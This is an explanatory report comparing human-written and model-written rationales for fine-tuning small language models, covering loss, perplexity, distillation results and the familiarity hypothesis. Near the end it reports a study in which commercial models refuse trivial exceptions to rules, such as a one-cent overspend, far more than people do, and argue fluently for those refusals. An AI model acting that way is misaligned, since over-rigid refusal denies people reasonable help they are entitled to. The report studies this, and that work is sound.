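# Training small language models on human-written or model-written explanations

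## What rationales are and how a model is trained on them

Small language models are text-predicting programs with roughly a hundred million to ten billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They are cheap to run, so an organisation that needs to do one task many times will often fine-tune one, which means training it further on examples of that task. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with the right answer. Researchers have also tried adding a written explanation of why the answer is right, called a rationale. Either people or a larger language model can write the rationales, and researchers disagree about which make better training material. Some favour model-written rationales because they are cheap to produce and easy for a small model to learn. Others think human-written rationales contain something that model-written ones lack, and a third group thinks the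 author hardly matters as long as every example follows the same steps.

### From a label to a rationale

Natural language inference is a convenient task for seeing the difference. The input is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). Here is an item invented for this purpose:

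> First sentence: A man in a yellow raincoat is pushing his bicycle up a hill.
> Second sentence: A man is riding his bicycle.
> Label: contradiction

A labelled example stops there. Nothing in it connects the sentences to the label, and a model trained on thousands of such items has to pick up the connection from the pairings alone. A rationale puts it into words. A person might write this one (also invented):

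> You can't ride a bike while you're pushing it.

A large language model would more likely produce something like this (invented again):

> In the first sentence, a man is pushing his bicycle up a hill. In the second, he is riding it. Pushing a bicycle means walking beside it, and riding one means sitting on it and pedalling. He cannot do both at once, so the sentences contradict each other.

Model-written explanations often include steps that a person would leave out because another person would fill them in unasked. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) reproduces two solutions to a school problem about the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human-written one puts the numbers into the distance formula in a single line, then adds that 8, 15 and 17 are the sides of a well-known right triangle. The one from OpenAI's GPT-4 states the formula, explains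 where it comes from, substitutes the numbers and simplifies line by line. Across the set of algebra problems that includes this one, the human-written solutions averaged 162 tokens (words or fragments of words) and GPT-4's averaged 327.

### The loss, and four things to train on

A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of a chosen target text become more probable. For an input x and a target y of T tokens, the quantity that training drives down, the loss, has the following form, which Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, average over the whole training set:

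L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

A token adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model assigns it probability 0.9, 0.69 at probability 0.5, and 4.6 at probability 0.01, so surprising tokens dominate. The sum depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the target's tokens, not on whether the target is true or well argued.

Researchers usually keep this formula and vary y. When they train on the label alone, y for the bicycle item is the word "contradiction". To train on rationales, they can put the explanation before or after the label, or split the item into two separate tasks. The model being trained is called the student. If a larger model wrote the training text, the larger model is called the teacher and the procedure is called distillation.

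| Format | What the student learns to write | Can the rationale affect the label at run time? | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | "contradiction" | There is none | One short output |
| Rationale then label | The explanation, then "contradiction" | Yes | The whole explanation has to come first |
| Label then rationale | "contradiction", then the explanation | No | The user can stop after the label |
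| Two tasks | The label on one instruction, the explanation on another | No, if the label comes from the label task | One short output |

The third column follows from the order in which the student writes the rationale and the label. When the rationale comes first, the student computes the label's probability given its own rationale, p(label | x, rationale). This is a chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. When the label comes first, its probability is p(label | x), and the rationale written afterwards can't change it. A rationale that comes first can influence the label, but it may not, which is why researchers have devised tests of faithfulness.

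In the two-task format the losses are mixed:

L = α · L(label task) + (1 − α) · L(rationale task)

In *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues chose the weight α by testing nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on held-out questions. They also tried three versions of the second task: writing the rationale from the question alone, writing it with the answer stated, and writing a rationale that leads up to the answer. In every version, they took the student's final labels from the plain label task. The 2023 method Distilling Step-by-Step also trains its students on two tasks.

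Training on a rationale can affect a model's labels even when the rationale comes after the label or in a separate task, because the loss on the rationale's tokens changes the same parameters that later produce the label. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) separated this effect from that of having the rationale as context for the label. They used a seven-billion-parameter teacher to write rationales for three sets of commonsense questions, then trained three small students on the same rationales placed either before or after the label. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the student GPT-2 reached 63.1% accuracy without rationales, 67.2% with rationales before the label and 70.9% with rationales after it. The after-label version had the highest accuracy in all nine combinations of student and dataset.

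They then shuffled the words of each rationale. This hardly mattered when the rationale came after the label (GPT-2 still reached 69.6%), but accuracy fell to 34.6% when it came before. Apparently, a few words linking the question to its answer were enough to help the label-first students during training. The students had no more than about two billion parameters and the questions needed little calculation, so the result may not carry over to long arithmetic. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fine-tuning on chains of thought, recommends writing the label first mainly for small models on simple tasks. Writing the rationale first lets a student break a hard problem into parts before answering, but it makes answers slower and lets early mistakes carry through to the label.

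### Perplexity

Much of the argument over who should write rationales turns on how predictable a text is to the student before training. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

*Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025) uses this formula to choose which of a teacher's rationales to train on, by comparing the student's perplexity before and after it receives each rationale. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at a perplexity of k, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means it predicted every token with certainty.

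Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, on solutions to competition mathematics problems. At the start of training, its loss was 0.86 on human-written solutions and 0.57 on solutions written by a larger Gemma model that ended in the right answer. If these are means per token, the model's uncertainty at a typical token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.36 equally likely options (exp(0.86)) for the human-written solutions and 1.77 (exp(0.57)) for the model-written ones. This conversion only illustrates the arithmetic. The same study separately reports a perplexity of 3.996 for the human-written solutions, which would correspond to a mean loss of about 1.39, so the two calculations must have differed somewhere, perhaps in which tokens they covered.

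Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a different student would give different numbers. Ren and colleagues use it to measure familiarity, meaning how close a training text is to what the student would itself write. For the two students they tested, answers from language models had lower perplexity than people's answers to the same questions. But low perplexity doesn't show that a text is correct. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger Gemma model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and wrong answers. The starting loss on these was 0.59, almost the same as on the good ones.

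### Where the rationales come from

People wrote the first large collections of rationales. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced about 100,000 algebra problems with worked solutions. The collection began with about 34,000 multiple-choice questions like those in graduate admission tests. Crowd workers saw five of these at a time, picked one, and wrote a similar question with a new rationale and answer. The training target was already the rationale followed by the letter of the correct option.

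The e-SNLI dataset followed in 2018 and became the standard source of explanations for natural language inference. It adds written explanations to about 569,000 sentence pairs that already had labels. In one pair, a race dog runs on a track in the first sentence and around his yard in the second, and the explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations, most of which people annotated by hand. Some contain only highlights, which are words an annotator marked in the input. Others contain free-text explanations, which this report calls rationales.

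The review's comparison of e-SNLI with CoS-E, a 2019 collection of explanations for commonsense questions, shows how much the instructions matter. Both had workers highlight words in the input before writing an explanation. The e-SNLI guidelines also required explanations to make sense on their own, and its creators removed text that matched any of 56 uninformative templates. CoS-E had fewer rules and checks, and "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different items, probably all from one annotator. Even with its guidelines and filtering, e-SNLI has explanations that largely fall into 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y", though Wiegreffe and Marasović think some of this regularity is natural to the task.

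They also point out that annotators often explain a label that someone else assigned, which complicates any contrast between a person's reasoning and a model's. If an annotator doubts the label, the explanation is a hypothesis or a guess. A rationale is label-conditioned if its author already had the correct answer, and both people and models write such rationales.

The move to model-written rationales began with a comparison that used this label-conditioned method. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3 (about 175 billion parameters) to write an explanation given a question, its correct label and 8 to 24 worked examples. Crowd workers then compared GPT-3's explanations with those in existing datasets. When the worked examples came from those datasets, workers preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's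 by 45% to 20%, but preferred e-SNLI's human-written explanations to GPT-3's by 64% to 25%, with the rest ties. When the researchers wrote better examples themselves, e-SNLI's lead narrowed to 50% against 41%. Because GPT-3's explanations varied in quality, the researchers sampled five per item and trained a filter on workers' yes-or-no judgements of whether each was acceptable.

From 2022, the grading also became largely automatic. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write a rationale before each answer. They kept the rationale if the answer was right. If it was wrong, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for a rationale leading to it. They then trained the same model on its rationales, leaving out the hints. Li and colleagues applied the same ideas to separate, smaller student models.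 They compared rationales written without the answer and kept only when correct, rationales written with the answer in view, and a hybrid that used the second method when the first failed. Seven human-written examples in the prompt set the style for the whole dataset, so "model-written" rationales usually involve some human work.

Checking only the final answer takes little effort but lets bad reasoning through. Chandra and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem about choosing four courses, which must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. When counting the programmes with only one mathematics course, the model chose one more course from the remaining three, but the student still needed two. There are three ways to do either, so the total was the correct 9 and the filter would have kept the solution. The researchers read ten solutions with correct answers from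 the same model and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. Flawed reasoning presumably gets through more often with multiple-choice questions, since a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time.

### Four ways to judge the result

A student trained in any of these ways can be evaluated on at least four things. Label accuracy is how often its answers are right. Human-likeness is how closely its rationales match people's in content, steps and variety. Faithfulness is how well a rationale reflects what produced the answer. Usefulness is whether reading the rationale helps a person, for instance to catch the model's mistakes. Many studies measure plausibility, which is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader and overlaps with several of these.

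A model can give a plausible rationale for a wrong answer. In an example from *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023), a small model was asked where Danny might be if he needed to catch a flight but stayed in an object made for humans to relax in. The model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. A person could easily have written that, but the dataset's answer is "bed", so a reader who trusted the explanation would be misled. Such cases were the minority. On all four tasks in the study, answers with plausible explanations were right much more often than answers with implausible ones.

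A student can also answer correctly but write a nonsensical rationale. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a GPT-2 student on shuffled rationales, and it answered about 70% of its questions correctly. If it had been allowed to continue past the label, it would presumably have produced scrambled words. Faithfulness is harder to judge from the text than accuracy or plausibility. When a student writes its label first, the reason that follows cannot have produced the answer, even if the answer is right and the reason is clear and sensible. The reason may still correctly describe what did produce the answer.

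## The case for model-written rationales

People who favour model-written rationales mostly care about label accuracy, and their simplest argument is cost. To explain ten thousand training questions, a company can pay people to write every explanation, or it can write about ten by hand, put them in a prompt and have a large model produce the rest. If the company later wants five more explanations of every question, the model can write those too.

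One argument for model-written rationales is that they would be better training material even if human-written ones were free. On this view, a student model learns more from a teacher model's text because it resembles what the student would write, so less of the training goes into imitating unfamiliar wording. If that's right, careful human-written solutions should become better training material when a model rewrites them, and a model's faulty solution might even be more useful than a person's correct one. Both predictions have held in some experiments, but not in all.

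### Early results against label-only training

The first studies tested whether a large model's rationales helped at all. Researchers had some reason to doubt it, because in a 2020 study T5, a family of Google models, was about as accurate when trained on human-written explanations as when trained on labels alone. Li and colleagues suspected that the explanations were at fault, since crowd workers often write ungrammatical or illogical ones. They used explanations from GPT-3 instead, with the same training formats plus one of their own.

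The main student model was T5-base (220 million parameters). Label-only training gave 63.1% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, 58.6% on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps) and 58.1% on OpenBookQA (four-option questions that combine given facts with common knowledge). The best results with GPT-3's explanations were 64.5%, 61.1% and 60.7%. The gains were small, but every combination of training format and explanation method beat label-only training on every dataset. With only 50 training questions from CommonsenseQA, explanations raised accuracy from 21.9% to 29.3%. The best setting for 50 questions put 90% of the training weight on the explanations, compared with 40% for 400 questions, which suggests that explanations matter more when labels are scarce.

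In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) trained student models to write the rationale before the label. They prompted a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to think step by step, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained smaller GPT-3 models on them. For the largest student, with 6.7 billion parameters, this method beat label-only training on seven of twelve tasks. On questions about dates, it raised accuracy from 14.4% to 60.4%. It did worse on the other five tasks, including CommonsenseQA, where it scored 56.8% against 76.2% for label-only training. This is consistent with Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that small students answer such questions better when the label comes first.

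The same study is the best early evidence that training on more solutions per problem helps. When the researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem in MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 6.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. With eight solutions per question, the student reached 83.8% on the date questions, ten points above its teacher. Researchers are unlikely to pay people to write 64 solutions to each arithmetic problem.

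In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained T5 students in the two-task format with a larger teacher, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. With T5-base, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.5% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, and from 43.6% to 49.6% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset. A student trained this way on an eighth of e-SNLI's examples did better than one trained on all of the labels. After training on 80% of ANLI, a T5 model with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM, which had only a few worked examples in its prompt.

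None of these three studies trained a student on human-written rationales for comparison, even where such rationales already existed. Hsieh and colleagues used e-SNLI, which was built around human-written explanations, and Li and colleagues did not use the annotations that come with StrategyQA. The results therefore support using a large model's rationales over using none, but they provide little evidence about whether models or humans write better ones.

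### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2024, Ren and colleagues made the missing comparison between human-written and model-written training text. They took five datasets that already had human-written solutions or explanations and had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 answer the same training questions. They then trained two student models, Mistral-7B and the somewhat larger Llama2-13B, on each version, using at most 1,000 examples at a time. Training on GPT-4's text gave higher accuracy than training on the human text in all ten combinations of student and dataset, and training on Claude's text did so in nine.

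The table gives their results for three of the datasets: GSM8K (school-level word problems), the algebra part of MATH (competition problems), and ECQA (commonsense questions with added explanations). They measured perplexity with the student model before training it.

| Student and dataset | Perplexity, human text | Perplexity, GPT-4 text | Accuracy, human text | Accuracy, GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
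| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.54 | 2.35 | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH algebra | 5.83 | 2.20 | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B, ECQA | 51.3 | 6.35 | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Llama2-13B, GSM8K | 3.27 | 2.30 | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Llama2-13B, MATH algebra | 5.15 | 2.59 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| Llama2-13B, ECQA | 11.96 | 5.33 | 63.1% | 65.6% |

Mistral already scored 41.3% on GSM8K before any training, so training on a thousand human-written solutions added only two points. Training on human text also hurt other skills more. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy fell to 25.8% after it trained on ECQA's human-written explanations, but rose to 46.2% after it trained on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions. Length could explain part of this difference, since the human explanations averaged 74 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 177, and a model that learns to answer briefly will probably do worse at arithmetic.

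The researchers' explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that text from one language model is familiar to another, perhaps because they trained on overlapping data, and that a student learns better from familiar text. The table fits this hypothesis, since the human text has the higher perplexity in every row. But the size of the perplexity gap predicts the accuracy gain poorly. For Mistral, the gap is by far the widest on ECQA, where the gain is smallest.

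A better test would change the wording but keep the reasoning. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then measured each student's perplexity on both versions. They compared training on the less familiar (higher-perplexity) versions with training on more familiar ones. Accuracy was lower with the less familiar set in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Mistral's accuracy on algebra was 30.3% with GPT-4's familiar answers (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% with its unfamiliar ones (4.66). This is fairly strong evidence, but the less familiar version of an answer may also be clumsier or contain a mistake.

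The researchers also tried to get the benefit without a stronger teacher. Mistral rewrote the human-written solutions in its own style, and they kept only the rewrites that still ended in the right answer. On GSM8K, only 74% of the rewrites met this condition, but training on them gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the full set of originals. On algebra, most of the rewrites failed, leaving only 240. Training on these gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human-written solutions to the same problems. In another experiment, GPT-4 corrected the student model's own attempts with as few changes as possible. The corrected attempts were shorter than GPT-4's own answers, and training on them gave similar accuracy, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from GPT-4's superior reasoning.

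Familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity, leaves much unexplained in some of the other results. When GPT-4 rewrote the human GSM8K solutions, Mistral's perplexity rose slightly, from 4.54 to 4.77, but its accuracy after training also rose, from 43.4% to 47.1%. On algebra, GPT-4's ordinary solutions and its explicitly step-by-step ones had similar perplexity for Mistral (2.20 and 2.25), but training on the step-by-step ones gave 23.9% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for the ordinary ones.

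### Learning from wrong answers

If familiarity matters enough, a teacher model's wrong solution could be better training material than a person's right one. Chandra and colleagues tested this in December 2025. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem, then picked, where possible, one that ended in the right answer and one that didn't. They trained student models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the right solutions, the wrong solutions or the human-written ones.

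Besides MATH and GSM8K, the experiments used MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and Countdown, in which the student combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Countdown has no human-written solutions. The "prompted only" column shows the student's accuracy before training, which is the higher of its scores with no worked examples and with four.

| Student and dataset | Prompted only | Human text | Teacher text, right answer | Teacher text, wrong answer |
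|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 53% | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | – | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 69% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | – | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | – | 40% | 49% | 43% |
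| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | – | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 6% | – | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 16% | – | 38% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 9% | – | 34% | 18% |

Both kinds of teacher text beat human text in every comparison that included human text, except in the two Qwen rows for mathematics. The result for Gemma-2-2B on MATH is the most thoroughly checked. Over five runs, the model averaged 16.2% when trained on human text, 22.3% on teacher text with right answers and 18.3% on teacher text with wrong answers, and every standard deviation was below one point. Both teacher sets also beat human text under six combinations of batch size and learning rate. The amount of data can't explain this, since there were 7,500 human-written solutions and only about 6,000 of each teacher kind.

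On GSM8K, training on wrong answers worked slightly better than training on right ones, but this is weak evidence. The teacher made so few mistakes on these problems that each training set had only 594 examples, and the difference was one or two points. On Countdown, where a single wrong operation makes a solution useless, training on right answers gave far higher accuracy. Even there, every student trained on wrong answers did better than it had with prompting alone.

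A wrong solution can help mostly because much of it is right. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, then one bag tears and half its sugar falls out. The teacher model correctly calculates that each bag held 6 kilos and that the torn one has 3 left, but it then counts the other three bags as 3 kilos each and gets 12 instead of 21. A student trained on this solution gets three good steps and one bad one. The researchers read ten of the teacher's wrong solutions to MATH problems and judged that six had only minor faults.

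The headline numbers warrant caution for two reasons. First, each accuracy in the table comes from the point in training where the model scored best on the test questions. Averaged over the whole run, Llama's accuracy on MATH was 17% with human text and 15% with the teacher's wrong answers, which reverses the order in the table. Second, training on human-written solutions made Gemma-2-2B and Llama no more accurate on MATH than prompting them with four worked examples (the "prompted only" column). The study may therefore show less about how good the teacher's text is than about how little these students learned from the human text under this particular training.

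Qwen is the main exception. It could already solve 53% of the MATH problems without help. Training on human-written solutions raised this to 56%, while training on Gemma's solutions left it at 52% or 53%. Nothing made much difference on GSM8K. Chandra and colleagues think Qwen had little left to learn from these datasets, and that Gemma may not suit it as a teacher. On Countdown, which Qwen could hardly do at first, it gained less from teacher text than Gemma-2-2B did but more than Llama did. On MBPP, teacher text outperformed human text by a wider margin for Qwen than for the other two models. A recent small model trained on ordinary school mathematics could well respond as Qwen did on MATH, in which case there would be little reason to discard human-written solutions.

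### Does familiarity explain the difference?

Chandra and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on the explanation, and the results support different conclusions. In one, the 27-billion-parameter teacher paraphrased the human-written MATH solutions, with instructions to follow the same logical steps. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, half the gain it got from the teacher's own correct solutions. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% for the teacher's own solutions. On MBPP, two of the three students did about as well with paraphrased human programs as with the teacher's own.

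The researchers take this as support for familiarity, but the paraphrases were hardly more familiar than the originals. Perplexity went from 3.996 to 3.873, which in terms of loss is a drop of about 0.03 per token:

ln(3.996) − ln(3.873) ≈ 1.385 − 1.354 = 0.031

The human solutions and the teacher's own differed by 0.29 in starting loss. The paraphrases seem to have closed about a tenth of that gap in familiarity but produced half of the gain in accuracy, so something else about them probably helped. The comparison is rough because the study's losses and perplexities don't quite match.

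One possible explanation is how the solutions end. In the study's printed example, the human-written solution stops at a fraction, while the paraphrase adds a sentence giving the final answer in the form specified by the test prompt. If this example is typical, part of what the student model learned was how to present an answer.

The other experiment separates familiarity from quality by training Gemma-2-2B on the teacher's thoroughly flawed solutions. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The teacher multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons, divided by a cube root and got 9.26, but the answer is 3. Such solutions were about as familiar to the student as correct ones, but after training on them it scored 8% on MATH, worse than the 12% it scored with no training and no worked examples.

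Mixtures of flawed and correct solutions gave results in between. With a quarter of the solutions wholly flawed, accuracy was 18%, one point higher than with human text. It fell to 14% when half were flawed and to 12% when three-quarters were. So familiar text can be harmful if its reasoning is bad enough, and familiarity can't fully explain why teacher text works. Familiar text seems to help when most of its steps are sound.

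Length could also explain the advantage of model-written rationales. Human-written solutions tend to be short, and a longer one gives the student more intermediate results to build on before it answers. But more length doesn't reliably help. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human algebra solutions into detailed steps, the solutions grew to 484 tokens and training on them gave Mistral 22.3% accuracy, while GPT-4's ordinary solutions, at 329 tokens, gave 30.2%. On MBPP, the human and GPT-4 programs were of similar length (72 and 79 tokens), yet GPT-4's gave 35.4% against 27.6% for the human ones. Many human solutions may still be too terse for a small model. When GPT-4 rewrote the algebra solutions in its own words, they grew from 163 tokens to 267 and accuracy rose from 20.6% to 31.0%, the best result of any GPT-4 version on that task. There's no way to tell how much of that gain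 came from the added length.

Uniformity of style is harder to rule out. A single teacher that answers every question under the same prompt tends to structure its solutions in the same way, while the human solutions in a large dataset come from many people with different habits. A student trained on the teacher's solutions has only one format to learn, so more of its training can go toward the mathematics. Perplexity measured before training would not capture this similarity between solutions, because it is calculated for each text separately. Testing the effect of uniformity would require comparing one careful human writer with many, or one teacher with a mixture of teachers, while holding familiarity constant. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Chandra and colleagues did that.

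In both studies, some of the best results came from training on human solutions that a model had reworded (31.0% for Mistral on algebra and 37% for Gemma-2-9B on MATH). These results fit the familiarity hypothesis, which is about how the text reads, much better than the view that models are better than people at finding solutions worth learning from. They also suggest a use for existing human-written solutions: having a model rewrite them and checking that the answers stay the same.

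### Why a stronger teacher can be a worse one

If the best training text is text that suits the student, the strongest available teacher may not be the best choice. Chandra and colleagues report a small example. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55% on MATH when trained on correct solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model in its own family, and 52% when trained on those from Gemma-2-27B, a model nearly twice the size of the Qwen teacher. Llama-3.1-8B did about as well when trained on its own correct solutions (23%) as on Gemma's (22%).

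This can happen because the loss doesn't measure whether the student could have worked out why each token of the teacher's solution comes next. Suppose a strong teacher writes "by symmetry, exactly half of the arrangements qualify". A large student may be able to check the symmetry. A small one that can't check it can still learn that such solutions often contain the phrase "by symmetry", and will then write it where there is no symmetry. A weaker teacher's solution that lists the arrangements would be easier to follow.

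Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a way to measure whether a student can follow a given solution. They take a teacher's solution that is known to be correct, show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of it, and have the student finish it four times from each point. The solution's recoverability is the share of these attempts that succeed:

R = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / 12

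Average recoverability on the same 1,000 solutions was 71.0% for the Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for the one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for the one with 4 billion. Most of the gap between the smallest and largest students came from the half of the solutions that the smallest had more trouble continuing. On that half, the smallest succeeded 48.0% of the time and the largest 84.8%. On the other half, they succeeded 94.0% and 99.1% of the time. So a correct solution can be usable for one student but too hard for another to continue from partway through.

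Recoverability also depends on how hard the problem is, so a low score may only mean that the student couldn't have solved the problem by any method. Showing that the teacher's method caused the low score would require several solutions to the same problem from different teachers.

To try to remedy this, the researchers trained each student to match the probabilities its teacher gave to all possible tokens, rather than just the single token the teacher wrote at each point, so that the student could also learn which alternatives were reasonable. Each teacher was only one size larger than its student. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose by 4.3 points for the smallest student and 2.6 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. It didn't change at 4 billion parameters and fell by a point at 8 billion. The smallest students, which had the most trouble following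 correct solutions, also seem to have the most to gain from this approach.

A stronger teacher can work at least as well as a weaker one, even for a small student. Hsieh and colleagues compared rationales from PaLM with rationales from GPT-NeoX, a smaller model with 20 billion parameters, and PaLM's were at least as good on all four datasets. PaLM's advantage was 2.5 points on arithmetic problems and almost zero on commonsense questions. The student had only 220 million parameters, so by the mismatch argument it should have struggled with PaLM's text. But the rationales were short, and the student wrote its labels in a separate task, so it could answer without first reproducing PaLM's reasoning. Mismatch is probably a bigger problem when solutions are long and the student has to reproduce every step before answering.

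Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) show in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that the obvious way to choose a teacher, taking the one whose sample text has the lowest perplexity under the student, can go wrong. Highly repetitive text is easy to predict, so it gets a low perplexity even if the student would almost never write that way. For Mistral-7B on ECQA, deliberately redundant answers had a perplexity of 4.94, while good, direct answers from a GPT-4 model had 5.55.

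Their alternative is self-aligned perplexity. The student first answers some of the questions itself. Then, when it scores a candidate text, its prompt includes one of its own answers to a different question, with an instruction to follow that style:

self-aligned perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, the student's own example, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The example comes from a different question so that the student can't copy the answer. It makes text in a different style more surprising, even when that text is repetitive. On GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had lower plain perplexity for Mistral than step-by-step answers did (1.96 against 2.09). Self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step answers (2.26 against 2.45), which did give higher accuracy (62.7% against 59.2%).

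Choosing the training text this way gave an average accuracy of 64.2% across 16 datasets and three student models of about seven or eight billion parameters. Always using Claude's direct answers, the best fixed policy, gave about 63.5%, and the average over all the options was 63.0%. The measure needs only 50 sample questions, but the gain is small.

The choice of source matters much more on some tasks than on others. Qwen2.5-7B, trained to call software tools, reached 45.7% accuracy with one source of training text and 33.9% with another. On GSM8K and algebra, the best and worst sources were less than two points apart. In these experiments, the source made a real difference only on tasks where the student was clearly more accurate with 1,000 training examples than with 100. Pooling all the sources was not a reliable way to avoid choosing. On the tool-calling task, Llama 3 reached 54.7% with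 1,000 examples from its best single source but only 49.0% with 6,000 examples from six sources, while Qwen did better with the pooled set.

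## The case for human-written explanations

The case for human-written explanations is strongest on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as judging whether a shop assistant was right to bend the returns policy. If the aim is for a model to decide such things as people would, the only standard is what people decide. A mathematics problem, by contrast, has the same answer whoever solves it, so a large model can write the solutions and a program can discard those with wrong answers.

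Suppose someone is buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The friend said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest bag costs $10.01. Most people would buy it, but a training example with only the label "yes" fits many rules, such as ignoring price limits, ignoring them for birthdays, or allowing a tiny overspend. The explanation "it's only a penny more" rules out most of these. A model trained on it might also decide correctly about flour at $25, or about a pizza customer who lives just outside the delivery area.

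A large model can write explanations too, but on questions of judgement its own view may need correcting. Its explanations may also be too uniform. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes models' moral explanations as almost robotically consistent across dilemmas, unlike people's.

### Exceptions to a rule

The flour question comes from the main experiment behind this view, which DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) report in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, first released in 2025 and revised in April 2026. They gave 303 people in the United States ten scenarios each. In every scenario, a policy stood in the way of what someone wanted, and the participant answered yes or no and then explained why. Each scenario had six versions, ranging from serious to trivial breaches of the policy, and each participant saw one version at random. The flour cost $25, $20, $15, $11, $10.25 or $10.01, depending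 on the version. Other scenarios involved a shirt that arrived torn, a student who mistook noon for midnight and handed in a paper late, and a driver at a red light who sees someone collapse up ahead.

People's answers depended on the details. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% would buy it. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 59.6% would serve a customer 10.01 miles away, but 90.6% would refuse one 25 miles away.

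The researchers asked 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same questions. The models refused most requests, no matter how small the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Prompting the models to reason about the decision changed little. When GPT-4o was told to judge by consequences, it still wouldn't buy the flour at $10.01, because the extra cent might upset the friend. When it was told to judge by virtues, it refused out of respect for the friend's instructions. A student model trained on these explanations would learn to argue fluently for a decision that hardly anyone would make.

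### Training on decisions and on reasons

DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' responses, with a separate model for each scenario. Some models trained on the answer alone ("Yes" or "No"). Others trained on the answer followed by the participant's explanation, about 18 words in total. To see how close each model came to people, the researchers averaged the difference in refusal rates over all N combinations of scenario and version:

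gap = (1/N) · Σ |model's refusal rate − people's refusal rate|

If 8% of people refuse to buy the flour and a model always refuses, that combination has a gap of 92 percentage points. The table gives the averages in points.

| Model | No training | Trained on labels | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
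| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

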